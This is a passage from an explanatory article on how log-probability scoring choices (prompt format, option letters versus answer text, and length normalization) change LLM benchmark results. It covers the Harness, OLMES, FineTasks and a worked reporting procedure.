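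The Harness prompt also differed from the original, leaving out the line that names the subject and adding the word "Choices:". HELM's prompt differed slightly too, but its scores stayed within 2.4 points of the original implementation's, so which text was scored probably mattered more than the prompt's wording.

Volunteers then changed the Harness to match the original code, and Hugging Face began to rerun the leaderboard. But developers can train models to fit a standard format, and Biderman and colleagues report that some did so by fine-tuning on details of the leaderboard's format, such as the separators used by particular versions of the Harness.

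### Later comparisons

*Beyond Metrics* (Pimentel, Christophe and colleagues, 2024) compared option-letter scoring in OpenCompass, another program, with three Harness-style ways of scoring complete answers. It used the same prompts throughout, without worked examples. The table shows two of the four models.

| Benchmark | Model | Letter | Raw sum | Per token | Per character |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
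| HellaSwag | Mistral 7B | 78.9 | 61.2 | 80.0 | 81.0 |
| | Llama 2 70B | 82.3 | 64.8 | 82.8 | 83.8 |
| MedQA (medical exams) | Mistral 7B | 24.0 | 42.9 | 39.8 | 38.3 |
| | Llama 2 70B | 25.1 | 50.8 | 47.1 | 47.0 |
| MMLU | Mistral 7B | 61.8 | 58.2 | 54.1 | 52.5 |
| | Llama 2 70B | 66.5 | 65.8 | 62.8 | 61.4 |
| OpenBookQA | Mistral 7B | 64.6 | 54.0 | 56.2 | 57.0 |
| | Llama 2 70B | 61.2 | 65.4 | 63.6 | 60.6 |

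For a single model and benchmark, the scores differed by 5 to 26 points. Llama 2 70B scored higher than Mistral 7B in every comparison except OpenBookQA by letter, where Mistral 7B led by 3.4 points. Pimentel and colleagues overlook this exception when they write that the larger model always won, though a gap of that size could be chance with 500 questions.

Length normalization corrects for the advantage that raw log-probability sums give short answers. *Beyond Metrics* and Hugging Face's post both say it corrects for an advantage of long answers, but Pimentel and colleagues' own data in *Beyond Metrics* contradict this. When Mistral 7B chose wrongly on HellaSwag by the raw sum, it tended to choose short endings. Normalization reduced this tendency on HellaSwag but introduced a length bias on MedQA, where correct and wrong answers are similar in length.

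Biderman and colleagues found that the best format depends on the model. On ARC-Challenge, the harder part of the ARC science questions, Mixtral 8x7B scored 56.7% by answer text and 81.3% by letter, while Falcon 7B scored 40.2% by answer text and 25.9% by letter. On ARC-Easy, GPT-NeoX 20B scored 72.4% by answer text but 26.5% by letter, about the same as guessing. They point out that if scoring by letter had been standard when EleutherAI trained GPT-NeoX, its developers might have decided that their training data was worthless.

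Published scores often can't be compared because developers leave out details of how they ran their evaluations. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) gives the example of a Gemini model that scored 71.8% on MMLU in Google's paper but 65.22% when outside researchers tested it, with five worked examples in both cases. It attributes such discrepancies to incomplete descriptions of prompts and developers' use of private evaluation code.

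### What the programs do now

According to the LM Evaluation Harness' *Metrics* documentation, acc_norm in the current version divides each answer's log-probability by its length in characters, whereas the developers' paper used bytes. A separate score, acc_bytes, divides by length in bytes. The built-in metrics still include no accuracy score that divides by the number of tokens.

The Harness uses some metric names for more than one calculation. In a task with several options, acc measures whether the correct one has the highest log-probability, but in a task with only one text to score, it measures whether the model would have produced that text by always choosing its most likely token. The Harness also calculates bits per byte in two ways. For the correct answers of a multiple-choice test, it averages the values for each question, while for a corpus it divides total bits by total bytes.

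The LM Evaluation Harness can also switch a task from lettered options to written answers with a short addition to the command. This makes formats easy to compare, but readers can no longer tell from a task's name how the model answered and need the exact command or configuration file.

Lighteval, Hugging Face's program, added per-token and PMI scores in a code change called *Probability Metric + New Normalization*. Its developers say that per-token scores worked better than per-character ones in most languages other than English. The other main program doesn't offer a per-token score.

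### OLMES

Gu and colleagues proposed OLMES in 2024 to specify every such choice in advance. To show that the field needed a standard, they compared published ARC-Challenge scores, some of which appear below. An L marks option-letter scores.

| Model | Open LLM Leaderboard | Llama 2 paper | Mistral 7B paper | Llama 3 model card | OLMES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 47.9 | 42.4 | – | – | 49.7 |
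| Llama 2 7B | 53.1 | 45.9 | 43.2 | 53.7 L | 54.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 59.4 | 49.4 | 48.8 | 67.6 L | 67.3 L |
| Mistral 7B | 60.0 | – | 55.5 | – | 78.6 L |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.2 | – | – | 78.6 L | 79.3 L |

On ARC-Challenge, Llama 3 8B scored less than a point higher than Llama 2 13B on the leaderboard, but 11 points higher in Meta's model card. Both evaluations used 25 worked examples, so both can be described as "25-shot ARC-Challenge".

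OLMES prescribes five hand-picked examples for each benchmark, with the correct answers spread evenly across the answer letters. It also fixes the exact prompts, which questions to use and how to average scores. For MMLU, OLMES gives each of the 57 subjects equal weight, while Biderman and colleagues consider it correct to weight every question equally, as the official script does. They say the choice can move a score by several points, but Gu and colleagues found that it usually makes little difference.

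To choose a normalization rule for each benchmark, OLMES compared the accuracy of 15 base models under four rules. PMI gave the highest accuracy for all 15 models on OpenBookQA and for 10 on ARC-Challenge. Per-character scores were best for all 15 on HellaSwag and for 13 on ARC-Easy. On MMLU, PMI was best for eight models and per-character scores for seven, but OLMES uses per-character scores there because they don't need an extra pass. On every benchmark, the chosen rule's accuracy was on average no more than 1.1 points below that of each model's best rule.

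OLMES also scores every model both by letter and by answer text and reports the better result. Weak models score near chance when they have to answer with a letter, while strong models score much higher by letter than by answer text. Llama 3 70B, for example, scored 93.7% on ARC-Challenge by letter and 69.0% by answer text. Using only one format would therefore hide differences among either the weak models or the strong ones.

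If only one score is published per model, two neighbouring scores may come from different tests. On ARC-Challenge, StableLM2 1.6B scores 50.6% by letter and Falcon 7B scores 49.7% by answer text. The near-tie doesn't show that they have similar knowledge of science, since StableLM2's prompt included the options and Falcon's didn't. Publishing both scores for every model would solve this, and the evaluator has to compute both anyway.

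Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, object that the OLMES settings were chosen by convention and by the accuracy they yield. This is mostly true of the length rules, but Gu and colleagues also considered how much computation the rules require. For BoolQ, they rejected per-character scores even though these raised some models' accuracy. High accuracy is a questionable goal on a benchmark like HellaSwag, where a model can score well above chance without being given the question.

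The Harness's developers prefer the procedure that most companies training models already use. Biderman and colleagues say that many of those companies don't let outsiders test their models, so copying their procedure is the only way to get comparable numbers.

### Choosing the set-up with the steadiest signal

Qian and colleagues judged whole evaluation set-ups by how useful they are to someone training a model. They used 26 models with 2 billion parameters, each trained on 100 billion tokens of Norwegian, Finnish, French or Spanish. Models in the same language differed only in their training data. The team tested 11 checkpoints (copies saved during training) of each model on a pool of 80 tasks. For multiple-choice tasks alone, they compared 1,488 combinations of prompt, format, length rule, metric and other settings.

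A good set-up should score well on three criteria:

- **Monotonicity:** scores rise as training goes on. It is the rank correlation between the number of training tokens and the score, averaged over the models.
- **Non-randomness:** scores are clearly above guessing. It is (best final score − score from guessing) / noise, where noise is the standard deviation of a model's last five scores, averaged over the models.
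- **Ranking consistency:** the order of the models stays the same. It is the average Kendall's tau between the rankings at neighbouring checkpoints, ignoring the early part of training.

If the best model ends at 45%, guessing gives 25%, and scores typically fluctuate by 2 points, then non-randomness is (45 − 25) / 2 = 10. The three criteria have different scales, so Qian and colleagues converted each to a percentile among all set-ups and averaged the percentiles.

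Model rankings can depend heavily on the evaluation set-up. One study ranked six Norwegian models in two ways. The first scored the answer text with summed log-probabilities, without length normalization, and reported accuracy. The second scored the option letter with per-character log-probabilities and reported the probability of the correct answer. The two set-ups also combined the tasks differently. Kendall's tau between the final rankings was −0.6, so 12 of the 15 pairs of models changed order. The model trained on the MADLAD-400 web corpus fell from first place to last, and two models trained on machine-translated text rose from the bottom to the top.

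A developer could therefore have picked the opposite training data depending on the evaluation set-up. Five parts of the set-up changed at once, so the comparison can't show which one caused the reversal. Small models also hadn't learned to use option letters, so the second ranking may be less trustworthy.

Qian and colleagues compared pairs of set-ups that differed in only one choice and calculated how often each option won, averaged over the criteria. They repeated this with checkpoints of three larger models, OLMo 3 7B, Apertus 8B and Prelude 9B.

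| Choice | Option | Wins, 2-billion-parameter models | Wins, larger models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metric | Probability of the correct answer | 93% | 63% |
| | Accuracy | 6% | 37% |
| Format | Answer text | 76% | 61% |
| | Option letter | 20% | 38% |

Accuracy performs poorly in small models because it does not reflect gradual gains in the correct answer's probability. It beat the other metrics on monotonicity in 53% of comparisons in the larger models, up from 9% in the small ones. Option letters gained most on ranking consistency, rising from 33% to 71%. These shifts are suggestive at best because they are based on only three larger models.

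The results for length rules were much less decisive. Per-character normalization won 55% of its comparisons in the small models, mostly because of its results on non-randomness. PMI did best on non-randomness, winning 66% of comparisons, but it won only 18% on monotonicity, and its non-randomness figure fell to 17% in the larger models. Using five worked examples beat using none in 70% of comparisons, which is stronger evidence than any length rule has.

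A third format lists the options without letters and scores their full text. It did best for the larger models in Norwegian. But the team behind Hugging Face's FineWeb training data, replying to jordane95 in *MMLU evaluation setting*, said it had generally done worse than both standard formats. Neither result is enough to recommend or reject it in general.

### Tests in other languages

Hugging Face had used similar criteria in 2024 to choose the tasks in FineTasks. *Scaling FineWeb to 1000+ languages* describes this collection of tests, which covers nine languages including Arabic, Swahili and Telugu. Its developers used 73,000 hours of GPU time to train 49 models with 1.5 billion parameters each and run them on 185 candidate tasks, of which they kept 96.

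FineTasks sought an average rank correlation of at least 0.5 between training steps and scores, and a signal-to-noise ratio above 20. The ratio is the average score divided by the variation between training runs with different random seeds. Unlike Qian and colleagues' non-randomness measure, it doesn't subtract the score expected from guessing. A yes/no task on which every model scores 50%, give or take 1 point, has a ratio of 50 even though no model does better than guessing. FineTasks therefore needed a separate check that scores were above chance.

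A task that worked in one language often failed in another, even when it was translated the same way. XNLI, a test of whether one sentence implies another, gave reliable scores in six of seven languages but not in Chinese. The developers tried four Chinese versions, and only the one that native speakers wrote was reliable. No scoring rule was best everywhere, and sometimes one rule gave steadier progress while another gave less noise.

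This is a reason not to extend the later preference for per-character scores to Thai or Telugu, whose scripts and tokenization differ greatly from those of four European languages. It doesn't contradict that preference, since Qian and colleagues didn't test per-token scores.

FineTasks used answer texts to select tasks with small models, then switched to option letters to compare 35 finished models. Some models trained mainly for one language wrote well but scored near chance on knowledge and reasoning. The developers suggest that these models may not have learned the lettered format. If so, the switch penalized models that the collection should help develop. *FineWeb2* (2025), the project's follow-up, also chose tasks by measurable criteria and supplied the definitions that Qian and colleagues used.

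### Why a steady signal can still mislead

Qian and colleagues acknowledge that a set-up can do well on their three criteria and still measure only a narrow skill. For example, a score based only on how much probability a model gives to ordinary, grammatical sentences would rise throughout training, end far above that of a random model and probably rank models consistently, without measuring anything about science or reasoning.

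Their preferred metric is open to this objection because it doesn't use the wrong answers, so a model can improve its score by becoming better at predicting exam-style text in general. The metric is the probability of the correct answer with per-character normalization, exp(L / characters), where L is the answer's log-probability. This equals 2 to the power of minus the bits per character. For " breathing mask", with L = −3.51 and 15 characters, it is 0.79.

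Qian and colleagues also tested the correct answer's share of the options' total probability, which, unlike the plain probability, compares the options. Its average overall score was 0.51, against 0.77 for the plain probability and 0.38 for accuracy. Both probability metrics change smoothly, so smoothness alone doesn't explain why the plain one did so well. Part of its advantage probably comes from models' general skill at predicting text. The comparison is rough because they tested the share only in Norwegian.

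General skill at predicting text may be worth tracking when choosing training data, where all models use the same tokenizer. But the metric would have the same problem as bits per byte when comparing tokenizers, since most of the difference could come from the format of the answers.

A scoring method can also do better on a criterion without adding information. Qian and colleagues ran each task with several prompts and kept either the best score or the average. Keeping the best score raised non-randomness in 80% of comparisons. But they measured non-randomness against the chance level of a single prompt, and the best of several scores is above their average even for a model that guesses. After only 2 billion training tokens, the best prompt was already 3 points more accurate than the average prompt.

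To show that a setup is valid, researchers would have to check it against the outcome they care about, such as written answers or the ranking of much larger models. FineTasks says that a stable ranking up to 30 billion tokens is necessary but not sufficient for predicting the ranking at 300 billion.

The criteria may not make sense in alignment research. Monotonicity is a reasonable criterion only if more training should raise the score, and there is no reason to expect that when the score measures a model's political opinions or its tendency to agree with users.

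### A reporting procedure

Biderman and colleagues ask researchers to publish their evaluation code and exact prompts, describe how they computed log-probabilities, and report the uncertainty of each score. These steps let others repeat a result. A study that must use log-probabilities, such as one that tests a base model, should also show whether its conclusion depends on the scoring method. The following procedure draws on the experiments described so far.

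A hypothetical study tests whether fine-tuning makes a model less likely to agree with false claims. It has 200 prompts, each with one agreeing and one disagreeing reply. In one prompt, the user says that Sydney is the capital of Australia.

The first step is to print the scored tokens. The agreeing reply is " Yes", ",", " Sydney", " is", " the", " capital", " of", " Australia" and ".". The disagreeing reply is " No", ",", " it", " is", " Can", "berra" and ".". The tokens show that both replies begin with a space and that the prompt does not end with one. The Harness automatically moves a trailing space from the prompt into the answer, but a researcher's own script may not.

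The second step is to count the tokens and bytes of each option. The agreeing reply has 9 tokens and 41 bytes, and the disagreeing one has 7 tokens and 20 bytes. If agreeing replies are longer throughout the study, dividing log-probability by length will tend to favour agreement.

**3. Score by at least two rules.** For this prompt, the invented log-probabilities give the following results.

| | Agree, before | Disagree, before | Agree, after | Disagree, after |
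|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw sum | −9.9 | −8.4 | −12.6 | −7.7 |
| Per token | −1.10 | −1.20 | −1.40 | −1.10 |
| Per byte | −0.24 | −0.42 | −0.31 | −0.39 |

The disagreeing reply ranked higher by the raw sum both before and after fine-tuning, while the agreeing reply ranked higher by the per-byte score both times. The per-token ranking changed from favouring the agreeing reply to favouring the disagreeing one. All three rules show a shift towards disagreement because fine-tuning made the agreeing reply less probable and the disagreeing reply more probable. No other way of dividing by length could reverse that shift. If both replies had become less probable, the direction of the shift could have depended on the rule.

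**4. Comparison with a sample of written replies.** The researcher lets both versions of the model answer 100 of the prompts freely, and a person reads the replies without knowing which version wrote them. The researcher should also count the prompts on which the written and scored choices match.

| Share of agreeing replies | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Raw sum | 34% | 21% |
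| Per token | 52% | 33% |
| Per byte | 71% | 60% |
| Written, 100 prompts | 41% | 22% |

**5. Stating whether the conclusion holds.** Here the researcher could write: "Fine-tuning reduced agreement with false claims by 11 to 19 points under three scoring rules and in written replies. We cannot tell from the log-probabilities how often the fine-tuned model agrees, because the estimates range from 21% to 60%." The 19-point difference in written replies has a standard error of about 6 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

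Experiments support some parts of this procedure better than others.

| Step | What experiments have tested | What is judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Print the tokens | Reading "B" instead of " B" lowered MMLU accuracy by up to 2.5 points | Whether printing the tokens makes people notice such errors |
| Count the lengths | Dividing by length raised Mistral 7B's HellaSwag score by about 20 points and lowered its MedQA score | How large a difference in length is acceptable |
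| Use two rules | The choice of rule can change which answer or model wins | Which rules to use, and how many |
| Read written replies | Written and scored answers often disagree, especially when the model can reply in any format | The sample size, and how many mismatches are too many |
| State what survives | Nothing directly | The whole step |

The first three steps need no further runs of the model if the program saved every answer's tokens and log-probabilities, which the Harness can do with a single option. PMI is the exception because it also needs each answer's score without the question. Apparently no one has published a test of whether studies that follow all five steps reach fewer wrong conclusions.
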